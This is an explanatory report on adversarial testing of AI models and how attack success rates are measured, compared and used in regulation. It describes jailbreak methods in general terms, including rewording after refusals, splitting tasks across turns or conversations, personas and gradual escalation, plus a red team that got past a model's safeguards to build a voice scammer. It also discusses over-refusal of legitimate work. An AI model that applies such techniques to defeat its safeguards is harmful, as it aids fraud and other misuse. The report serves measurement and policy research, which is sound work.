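# Multi-turn adversarial testing and attack success rates in AI regulation

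## Jailbreaks, adversarial testing and the rules that refer to them

Adversarial testing is the practice of trying to make an AI model fail so that its developer, a customer or a regulator can learn how it responds to deliberate misuse. Laws, technical standards and companies' own safety policies now refer to it. Testers often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of their attempts that got the model to break its safety rules. An attempt may be a single prompt or a longer conversation in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and these two methods can give quite different scores for the same model.

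### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Some of what they learn would be useful to a fraudster, a hacker or somebody trying to make a weapon, so developers add safeguards to keep the models from giving harmful help. One safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Another is a filter that checks both the user's messages and the model's replies, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses refusals and filters, and looks for misuse after the fact. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also controls who gets access.

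Developers use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that users can sometimes get harmful answers just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to resist them. But they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers who invent a new method tend to have an initial advantage.

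Stricter safeguards also increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic set the cybersecurity filters for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, and accepted that they would block more legitimate work. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that a developer has done a good job.

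A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks yield one mildly improper answer, while a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards across most requests in a harmful domain. The research organisation FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks in leading models, in the domains of cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass harm. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists 63 found for Grok 4.5 as of mid-July 2026, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

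An attack success rate usually counts trivial and serious successes equally. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to describe severity, and it has offered an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to identify Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores 0 now that every scanner detects it.

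*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document by AI scientists from several countries, reports that human experts and attack software can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, but that doing so now takes significantly more effort. OpenAI also reports improvement in its own models. In its tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%.

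### One prompt or a whole conversation

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. In a single-turn test, each attack is one turn. In a multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation and can adapt to the replies.

A conversation can succeed where a single prompt fails, even when each message in it is reasonable. Suppose a shop's customer-service bot may give refunds only within 30 days of purchase, unless the item is faulty. A customer who bought a coat 90 days ago asks for a refund, and the bot refuses. This is a failed single-turn attack. A more patient customer first asks what counts as a fault, and the bot's examples include a seam that is coming apart. The customer mentions a loose thread by the pocket and asks whether this might be how a seam starts to come apart. The bot agrees that it might. The customer then asks the bot to apply the exception it has just explained,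 and the bot gives a refund that the shop's rule doesn't allow.

Part of the explanation is that a language model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, so the bot's concession about the thread became part of the input for its next answer. The customer could also base each new message on the previous reply, which is impossible with a single prompt. A filter that checked the messages one at a time would have blocked none of them.

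Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, describe the broad forms that such pressure takes in real attacks: rewording a request after a refusal, dividing a task over several turns, adopting a persona, and escalating gradually. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in the matter. In their tests of 15 commercial models, 2.19% of single prompts and 11.16% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are for the model without the filters and extra instructions that a finished product would normally add. A finished product might do better, or worse if it connects the model to other software.

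Attackers can also split a harmful task across several conversations that each look innocent. Bengio and colleagues list this as a known kind of jailbreak, and OpenAI reports that, for Astra, it worked on how its safeguards handle context across conversations. A multi-turn test that stays within one conversation would miss such an attack.

### Discovering failures and measuring them

People in the field usually call adversarial testing "red teaming", after the military custom of having a red team play the enemy. Official definitions of the term differ. The public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done under controlled conditions and together with the people who built the system. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity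 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it more narrowly, as *third-party* evaluation of safety and security. Read literally, only NIST's definition covers a developer that tests its own model with its own staff. Neither definition mentions the number of turns or a score.

NIST's wording is about finding flaws, which was the original purpose of red teaming. A tester who gets the refund bot to pay out once has shown that it can happen, and the shop can start fixing it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It is valuable, especially for finding problems nobody had thought of, but it doesn't show how often the bot fails.

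In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how they tested, as part of Microsoft's internal red team, whether a fraudster could use a new language model to run scams by voice. They got past the model's safeguards and connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a score, would not have uncovered this, because benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people already know about. Once a red team has found a new kind of harm, it can help build a benchmark for it.

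Before measuring an attack success rate, testers have to decide which goals they will pursue, how hard they will try, and what counts as success. A goal is the harmful outcome an attacker seeks, such as getting a refund bot to grant an undeserved refund. Testers also need a judge, the person or model that decides whether a given reply was a success. For example, the judge has to decide whether the attack worked if the bot only promises to "see what can be done" about a refund. If testers hold 50 conversations with the bot and 4 of them end in a refund that it should have refused, the attack success rate is 8%.

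Discovery exercises look for attacks that work and do not measure how often attacks succeed. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a large competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems, but that count does not give a success rate without the number of attempts. Counts also depend on how well people search. When FAR.AI replaced its random search with hands-on steering by experts, its count of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 rose from 63 to 385, although the model had not changed.

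Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming traditionally produced descriptions of weaknesses but increasingly produces success rates, which people use to claim that one model is safer than another. They argue that many such comparisons are not valid, because studies define success differently or use judges that make different mistakes on different models. Incentives also differ, since a team looking for flaws tries to break the model in as many ways as possible, while a developer that has to report a rate benefits from a low one and can lower it by making the test easier.

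### Where a success rate can appear

Developers most often publish these results in a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model. The better cards report single-turn and multi-turn results separately. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers general safety tests, not only jailbreaks. The model responded badly to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well in multi-turn testing as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Either result alone would have given readers a different impression of the model. Developers also claim improvements without saying how large they are. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer sequences of steps.

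When developers publish attack success rates, outsiders can follow the trend. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compiled developers' own figures on prompt injection for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. In that comparison, prompt injection meant inputs designed to circumvent safeguards. Success rates fell slightly over the period, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

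A success rate can also be used in a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to release a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish such frameworks. The typical framework consists of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before release. Red teaming results often inform the decision about whether those safeguards are strong enough. A success rate could serve as the criterion, but Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power.

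The remaining place is a report to a regulator, which does not have to be public. The European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, both require developers to share information about risks in some cases.

### What a rule can require

A rule about adversarial testing can require the developer to carry out a test, to disclose the result, or to meet a numeric limit before releasing the model. Suppose a consumer regulator makes a rule for shops that use refund bots. Under a duty to test, a shop must have people try to talk its bot into bad refunds, and it has complied whether they succeed once or a hundred times. Under a duty to disclose, it must publish the share of test conversations that ended in a bad refund. It may launch the bot with a rate of 40%, but customers, investors and journalists can see the number. Under a numeric limit of, say, 5%, it may not launch the bot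 until the rate is below that.

The vaguer the duty, the more freedom developers have to decide what it requires in practice. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on interviews with people who do red teaming, offers some evidence of how organisations use that freedom. When they took on regulatory responsibilities, they often reduced their red teaming to the minimum that outside authorities had set. One interviewee's job was to make sure that a social media platform's bot did not use words from a banned list. Organisations also tended to do red teaming at the end of development, when any finding would be expensive to act on. Interviews cannot establish how common this is, but it is what one would expect when testing costs money and the rule does not specify what makes a good test.

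A numeric limit removes some of that freedom and makes the test method matter much more. Under a 5% limit, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed Cisco's single-prompt tests and failed its multi-turn tests. FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards addresses this by tying the minimum bar to a defined sample of common jailbreaks, so that every model is tested on the same sample. The standard is voluntary, and FAR.AI warns that passing does not guarantee security.

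Most existing rules are far less specific. Conley and Chang note that NIST's guidance on managing AI risk and the AI Act's article on the robustness of high-risk systems both call for adversarial or robustness testing, but that neither specifies whether the tester gets one prompt or a whole conversation. A developer can therefore satisfy such a rule with the kind of test on which its model looks best, and report the result however it likes. The question is whether rules should prescribe the kind of test, the way of reporting the result or a limit on the score, and whether attack success rates are reliable enough for that use.

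## How an attack success rate is calculated

To calculate an attack success rate, testers choose goals, turn each goal into one or more attempts, run the attempts on a particular configuration of the model, have a judge score the replies, and combine the scores into a percentage. Testers have considerable freedom at every step, and some of their choices can change the result by tens of percentage points for the same model.

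### From goals to a percentage

The goals usually come from a list of harmful requests, which testers write themselves or take from a published benchmark. HarmBench, which many researchers use, has a test set of 400 requests. The list determines which kinds of harm the rate covers and how hard the test is.

Testers then attempt each goal, and may send the request as it stands or disguise it. In a multi-turn test, an attempt is normally a whole conversation, and the attacker is often another language model.

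The configuration matters because it affects how the model replies. It includes the instructions given before the conversation starts, the maximum reply length, whether filters are on, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Except at the lowest temperature, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

The judge then marks each reply as a success or failure, or gives it a grade, with a cut-off for success. *SoK* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted a 4 or 5 as a success.

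Suppose that testers have 200 goals and make 5 attempts at each, or 1,000 attempts in all. The judge counts 60 successes, which fall on 40 of the goals. There are two obvious ways to combine these verdicts:

- ASR per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts = 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%
- ASR per goal = goals reached at least once ÷ all goals = 40 ÷ 200 = 20%

Both rates are correct. The 6% is the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen goal succeeds, and the 20% is the share of goals that an attacker reaches with five attempts at each. Neither can be calculated from the other. The same 60 successes would give a rate per goal of 6% if they fell on only 12 goals, five on each, and 30% if they fell on 60 different goals. The rate per goal also grows with the number of attempts at each goal, so it means little unless the testers publish that number. Under a limit of 10%, this model would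 pass if the rule used the rate per attempt and fail if it used the rate per goal.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, just as an opinion poll estimates what a whole population thinks. Testers should therefore say what they are estimating, which requires a threat model with three parts: a success criterion, which defines exactly which replies are undesirable; a distribution of goals, which describes the harmful requests the test is meant to represent; and the conditions, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

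For the refund bot, the criterion might be any refund that breaks the shop's written policy. The goals might be the undeserved refunds customers actually ask for, in the same proportions. The conditions might be one conversation of up to ten messages with a customer who has not seen the bot's instructions. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers could define an undesirable reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

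They then set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old treatment would not show which is better. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately measures the quantity it stands for. A larger sample does not fix a failure to meet either requirement.

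Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack method on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat model, against 0.31 for an established method, and concluded that the new one was more effective. But the new method collected 392 replies for each goal, 8 under each of 49 model settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising reply for the judge. The established method got one reply per goal. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the extra tries alone could have produced a large gap.

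Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment to see how much the settings contributed. They sent 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 replies to each under every setting. When they counted one reply per prompt, the success rate was about 0.2 and changed only at the highest temperatures. When they counted a prompt as successful if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures made the replies more varied, which mainly helps an attacker who can try many times.

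Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than simple repetition. They took the 160 prompts from a 2024 study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods, typically with about 50 tries per goal. They sent each prompt, undisguised, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on Llama 2, and most had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, and we can learn little about today's models from ones that old. Still, a high success rate after many tries is weak evidence of a clever attack unless the testers also report the rate for plain repetition.

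The same 160 prompts illustrate a failure of validity. Chu's team had also sent each prompt once, undisguised, and got success rates between 0.31 and 0.52 depending on the model, with rates of 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. Many of the "harmful" prompts were harmless, so these rates don't show that the models were very unsafe. One prompt asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chu's team had concluded from success rates above 0.80 that OpenAI's models were easy to misuse for politics. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. An answer to one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Several prompts only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, and truthfully answering yes is not doing it.

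Attack success rates are also hard to compare between kinds of harm. If a model scores 30% on hate speech and 10% on crime, it may be worse at refusing hate speech, or the test may have contained easier hate speech prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues found no accepted way to match the difficulty of prompts across categories. They think the comparison makes sense if the goals in each category reflect what real users ask for, because the rates then describe how the model behaves in use.

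### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Even with sensible goals and equal numbers of tries, the published rate counts what the judge *called* a success. Let *a* be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, the rate that testers should expect to see is:

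expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe models can get different scores. In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each model, so *a* is 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. But its error rates differ between the models. For model A, it counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives a score of 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. For model B, it counts 90% and 30%, which gives 0.60. A reader would conclude that model A is considerably safer, even though the same judge scored both models with equal accuracy.

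Researchers who tested Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, found that their judges often mistook its particular way of responding safely for harmful behavior, which rarely happened with other models. The choice of judge can even reverse how two models rank. In the same researchers' tests, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for one older Claude model and 40% for another, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

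If testers know the judge's error rates, they can turn the formula round and estimate the true rate:

*a* = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a developer reports a rate of 5%, and its judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03. The true rate is then about (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.9 − 0.03), or 2.3%. In 1,000 attempts, about 23 would succeed. The judge would correctly count about 21 of these, but it would also count about 29 failures as successes. More than half of the reported successes would be false, even though the judge is wrong about only 3% of failures. When attacks seldom work, the judge has far more failures than successes to misclassify.

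With this judge, even a model that resisted every attack would score 3% on average, so it would usually fail a regulator's limit of 2% because of the judge's errors. Above a true rate of about 23%, the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts, so the published figure is too low. Counting by goal makes false positives more likely. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a goal that the attacker never reaches in five attempts still has a 14% chance of at least one false success. If the attacker reached none of the goals in a test of 200, about 28 would still be counted as successes on average.

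Epidemiologists call this correction, which is older than language models, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for language models that judge other models' answers. People label a sample of the replies, and the testers compare those labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate its error rates. They then publish the corrected score with a margin of uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and the raw score is also 30%, so the corrected score is zero. In that case, testers need about 200 labelled replies to get the range of uncertainty below ten percentage points.

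This is a reasonable amount of work for a developer, but the result depends heavily on the estimated error rates, especially when the true rate is low. With an observed rate of 5% and a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.01 implies a true rate of 4.5%, while an FPR of 0.05 implies zero. In a sample of 100 attacks that people have labelled as failed, the judge with the lower FPR would wrongly count about one as a success, and the other about five. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, warn that estimates can drift towards implausible values when human labels are scarce. They restrict the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the labels, which adds a little bias but makes the estimate steadier.

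The correction also becomes unreliable if the judge can barely distinguish successes from failures, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero and small errors in the estimates greatly change the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. Model A and model B show what goes wrong when it doesn't. Comparing developers would therefore require people to label replies from each developer's model.

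### How good the judges are

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges differ when they score the same replies. They wrote 60 malicious questions in six categories and applied 11 jailbreak methods to each, making 660 attacks on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They discarded replies with obvious refusal phrases, since nearly any judge gets those right, and labelled 330 of the others by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it showed an understanding of the malicious question and answered it completely. Three people labelled 100 of the replies independently and agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

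The team then ran ten judging methods, including two of its own, on the 330 replies. The table shows four of them. HarmBench and JailbreakRadar are benchmarks that come with instructions for a model acting as judge, and Llama Guard is a model built to flag unsafe text. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Huang and colleagues published.

| Judge | Replies counted as successes, out of 330 | Resulting ASR | Accuracy |
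|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | 22% | (reference) |
| JailMeter | 74 | 22% | 97% |
| HarmBench instructions | 112 | 34% | 80% |
| Llama Guard | 0 | 0% | 78% |
| JailbreakRadar instructions | 305 | 92% | 29% |

So the same 330 replies could have produced a published rate of 0% or 92%, depending on the judge. Accuracy is a poor guide to which judge to trust. Llama Guard was 78% accurate without finding a single success, because 78% of the replies were failures. The HarmBench judge was almost equally accurate but produced a rate of 34%. The JailbreakRadar judge correctly labelled 72 of the 73 successes but also labelled 233 of the 257 failures as successes, because it tended to count any cooperative-sounding reply as a success, even if it lacked what the attacker had asked for.

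JailMeter cuts a reply into pieces, keeps those that bear on the original question, and revises that selection until it is relevant and concise. This removes the padding that many jailbreaks produce, such as fictional framing or computer code, which can mislead a judge. JailMeter then decides whether what remains completely answers the question. The 97% figure may overstate its performance, since its designers also wrote the criterion and built the test set. The set leaves out the easy refusals, so all of the judges would probably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary mixture of replies.

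A more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. JailMeter was 97% accurate when it ran on GPT-4o mini and 91% accurate on the larger GPT-4o. When Huang and colleagues gave the instructions of another benchmark, StrongREJECT, to the much newer GPT-5.1, it correctly identified no successful attacks, apparently because it applied the strict criteria too rigidly. A rule that prescribed a judge would therefore have to specify both the model and its instructions.

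*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results from a larger sample of 6,642 human labels on replies from four openly available models under several kinds of attack. On a balanced subset, in which half of the replies were harmful, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Combining the judges helped little, because on some goals they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest raw success rate had the lowest after correction for false positives. That attack made a very large number of tries, each of which gave the judge another chance to make a mistake.

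These results probably exaggerate the problem for everyday testing. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and the labellers disagreed with the judge on 78% of them. The sample was therefore full of replies that judges misclassify. The results still show that a judge can do well on ordinary text, as earlier studies had found, and fail on the unusual replies that attacks produce.

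The two studies also defined success differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked, while Huang and colleagues required a complete answer. The same half-useful reply could therefore count as a success in the first study and a failure in the second, and more accurate judges would not remove this difference because it comes from the success criteria. A regulator worried about weapons might want to count partial help, while one worried about consumer fraud might care only about usable answers.

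### Messages, conversations and goals

In a multi-turn test, evaluators must also choose whether to divide by the number of messages, conversations or goals, and the resulting rates can differ greatly.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a small multi-turn test of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, using an attacker model that Owiredu-Ashley had trained for the purpose. The attacker had one conversation with each model for each of five goals, making 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. The same three models served as judges, and each judge graded every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (a complete and usable answer). A conversation counted as a jailbreak, and ended, when at least two judges gave the same reply a 4 or more.

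The same 65 minutes of testing gives three different success rates, depending on what is counted. Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, a rate of 26.7%. The judges scored about 112 replies, so the rate per reply was about 3.6%. The attacks reached three of the five goals on at least one model, a rate of 60%.

The rate per reply is particularly easy to distort. In this experiment, three conversations succeeded in the first round and one in the second, while the 11 that failed ran for the full ten rounds. If Owiredu-Ashley had stopped after five rounds, the same four successes would have been divided by roughly half as many replies. The rate per reply would have been about 7%, while the rate per conversation would have stayed at 26.7%. A developer could therefore lower its rate per reply just by letting unsuccessful conversations run longer.

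Failures by the attacker can also distort the rate. The attacker model refused to write an attack three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those rounds did not test Gemini, but they still made it look somewhat safer.

ADVERSA is too small to rank the three models, as Owiredu-Ashley stresses. It also cannot show how accurate the judges were, because no human checked their verdicts. All three judges agreed on all four successes. Most of their disagreements were about whether a reply was a flat refusal or a polite one that acknowledged the topic, a distinction that doesn't affect the success rate. Judges may therefore be more reliable at counting successes than at grading replies on a finer scale, at least when the successes are as blatant as most of these were.

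Testers also have to decide how much of the conversation the judge sees. ADVERSA's judges saw one reply at a time. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful information earlier in the conversation. A judge that reads only the last reply would record a failed attack, and a judge that reads each reply separately might find none of them harmful enough to count as a success. A judge that reads the whole conversation can assess the combined information.

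Judging only the last reply also misses clear successes if the attacker continues after the model has given in. For two attack methods, *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reports that this missed between about 4% and 31% of the conversations that had succeeded at some point. *SoK* avoids this problem by counting a goal as reached if any reply within the turn limit qualifies, but this gives the judge more chances to mistake a failure for a success. With an FPR of 0.03 and independent mistakes, the judge would flag at least one reply in 26% of ten-turn conversations in which the attack failed.

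Some replies make sense only in context. Several of the political prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined led the model to ask for more details, such as which issues the campaign was about. A single-turn test ends there and should count the attempt as a failed attack. In a multi-turn test, the attacker can supply the details and may get the forbidden material in the next reply. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) therefore uses a judge that sees the earlier exchange when it scores a follow-up question, and reports separate success rates for the first and second turns. When the follow-up builds on the first answer, the researchers can ask it only if the first attack worked, so a second-turn rate of 80% could be based on very few attempts.

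Zhang and colleagues measured how much the judge affects success rates in multi-turn tests. They ran five published attack methods, each with its own judge, on 159 HarmBench goals. They then rescored the same conversations, counting a success only if three different judges all agreed. On GPT-5, the highest-scoring method's rate fell from 81.1% to 20.8%, which moved it from first place to third. Another method's rate fell from 71.1% to 12.0%, while the rate of one with a stricter judge fell only from 24.1% to 19.0%. Requiring unanimity removes many false positives but can also discard real successes. There were no human labels to show which happened more often, so the lower rates are not necessarily more accurate.

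The same experiment shows how much the success rate can depend on what counts as one attempt. Zhang and colleagues first let each method exchange up to 50 messages with the model per goal, including retries and fresh starts, and then limited every method to ten exchanges with no fresh starts. When each method used its own judge, the highest-scoring method's rate on GPT-5 dropped from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another stayed at about 24%. Without a limit on turns, retries and restarts, a success rate per goal therefore partly measures how long the testers were willing to continue.

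## What multi-turn tests find that single-turn tests miss

Published comparisons largely agree that attackers usually succeed more often when they can continue a conversation than when they get one prompt, and that the two kinds of test often rank models differently. The reason is less clear, because a longer conversation both adds the model's earlier replies to its input and gives the attacker more tries.

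### Cisco's paired tests

Conley and Chang ran single-turn and multi-turn tests on 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 466 attacks per model. Single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows four of the models.

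| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar single-turn attack success rates, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest single-turn rate of the four but the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. GPT-5.4's smaller versions, Mini and Nano, had multi-turn rates of about 12%, half that of the full model. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates were more than 15 percentage points apart. Five of those eight did worse over several turns, and the other three, all from Amazon, did better.

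xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with or without reasoning, the working-out a model does before it answers. With reasoning on, the multi-turn attack success rate fell by 44.83 points, from 88.30% to 43.47%, while the single-turn rate fell by only about 10 points, from 34.15% to 23.98%. A single-turn test alone would have shown that reasoning helps, but not how much it helps against multi-turn attacks. A success rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is also hard to interpret unless the testers say whether reasoning was on.

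The type of attack mattered much less than the model. Conley and Chang used five broad classes of multi-turn attack, such as role-play and gradual escalation. Averaged over all the models, the least effective class succeeded 20.04% of the time and the most effective 29.89%. Within every class, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

These rates do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that were likely to work, and the models lacked the safeguards of a finished product. Such safeguards can help. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its consumer website, the site's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Developers may also have updated the models since the study, and Cisco has a commercial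 interest in the results. Conley and Chang took the success verdicts from Cisco's existing records and did not recheck them.

The multi-turn rate is also measured per attack, not per conversation, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% means 52 attacks succeeded. These could have fallen in as few as about 11 of its roughly 97 conversations or as many as 52, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be anywhere from about 11% to 54%.

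### Open models and scripted conversations

Cisco had earlier found even larger gaps in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these models, some from 2024. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, of which 13.11% succeeded on average. In the multi-turn test, an attacker model pursued 96 harmful goals in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns, and the average success rate was 64.21%.

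All eight models did worse over several turns, but by very different amounts. The attack success rate for Google's small Gemma 3 1B rose from 15.33% to 25.86%, while the rate for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rose from 12.70% to 86.18%. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b had the same single-turn rate, 6.35%, but multi-turn rates of 54.20% and 39.66%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, as both the attacker and the judge in the multi-turn test, so some of the recorded successes may be judging errors.

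In Cisco's multi-turn tests, the attacker could react to the model's replies. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 10,389 scripted attack conversations, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 harmful goals. The attacker's messages are the same whatever the model replies, so the test is easy to repeat, and any advantage over single prompts must come from something other than reacting to the replies.

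The scripts still did better than single prompts aimed at the same goals, and the advantage grew with the number of turns. Song and colleagues looked in particular at the five kinds of harm where single prompts had worked least often. In one of them, six-turn scripts had a success rate 44.8 points higher.

However, the comparison favours the scripts. To build the collection, Song and colleagues generated scripts, tried them on several models and kept those that worked. They then used the successful scripts to train a better generator. The single prompts came from a different program. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well each set of attacks had been tuned, and the high success rates are weak evidence of how often a newly written six-turn attack would work.

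### More turns are also more tries

The customer with the coat got a refund by building on what the bot had already said. Suppose another customer closes the chat after each refusal, opens a new one and asks again in different words, and the bot grants the refund on the eighth try. A test with one prompt per goal would probably have missed this weakness too, even though the customer didn't need a long conversation.

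A test that compares one prompt with a ten-turn conversation cannot distinguish these two customers. Neither of Cisco's studies reports allowing the same number of replies in both kinds of test. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that resending a prompt could produce more successes, because models don't always answer the same way, and they list repeated prompts as a subject for further research.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a single prompt succeeds with probability *p*, and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

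success within *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is the average over a set of prompts, this is the highest success rate that resending the same prompts could achieve. The real rate would be lower, because some prompts work often and others never work, however many times the attacker sends them.

Ten single-turn tries at a 2.74% success rate would succeed against GPT-5.4 at most 24% of the time, which is almost exactly its multi-turn rate. Ten tries against Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed at most 20% of the time, well above its multi-turn rate of 11.16%. Extra tries could therefore explain the whole gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates for both models, though this doesn't prove that they do. They can't explain the whole gap for some of the open-weight models. Ten tries would succeed at most 74% of the time against Qwen3-32B and 48% against Phi-4, but the measured multi-turn rates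 are 86.18% and 54.20%. Unless the multi-turn test had easier goals or a more lenient judge, the conversations must have added something that repetition alone would not.

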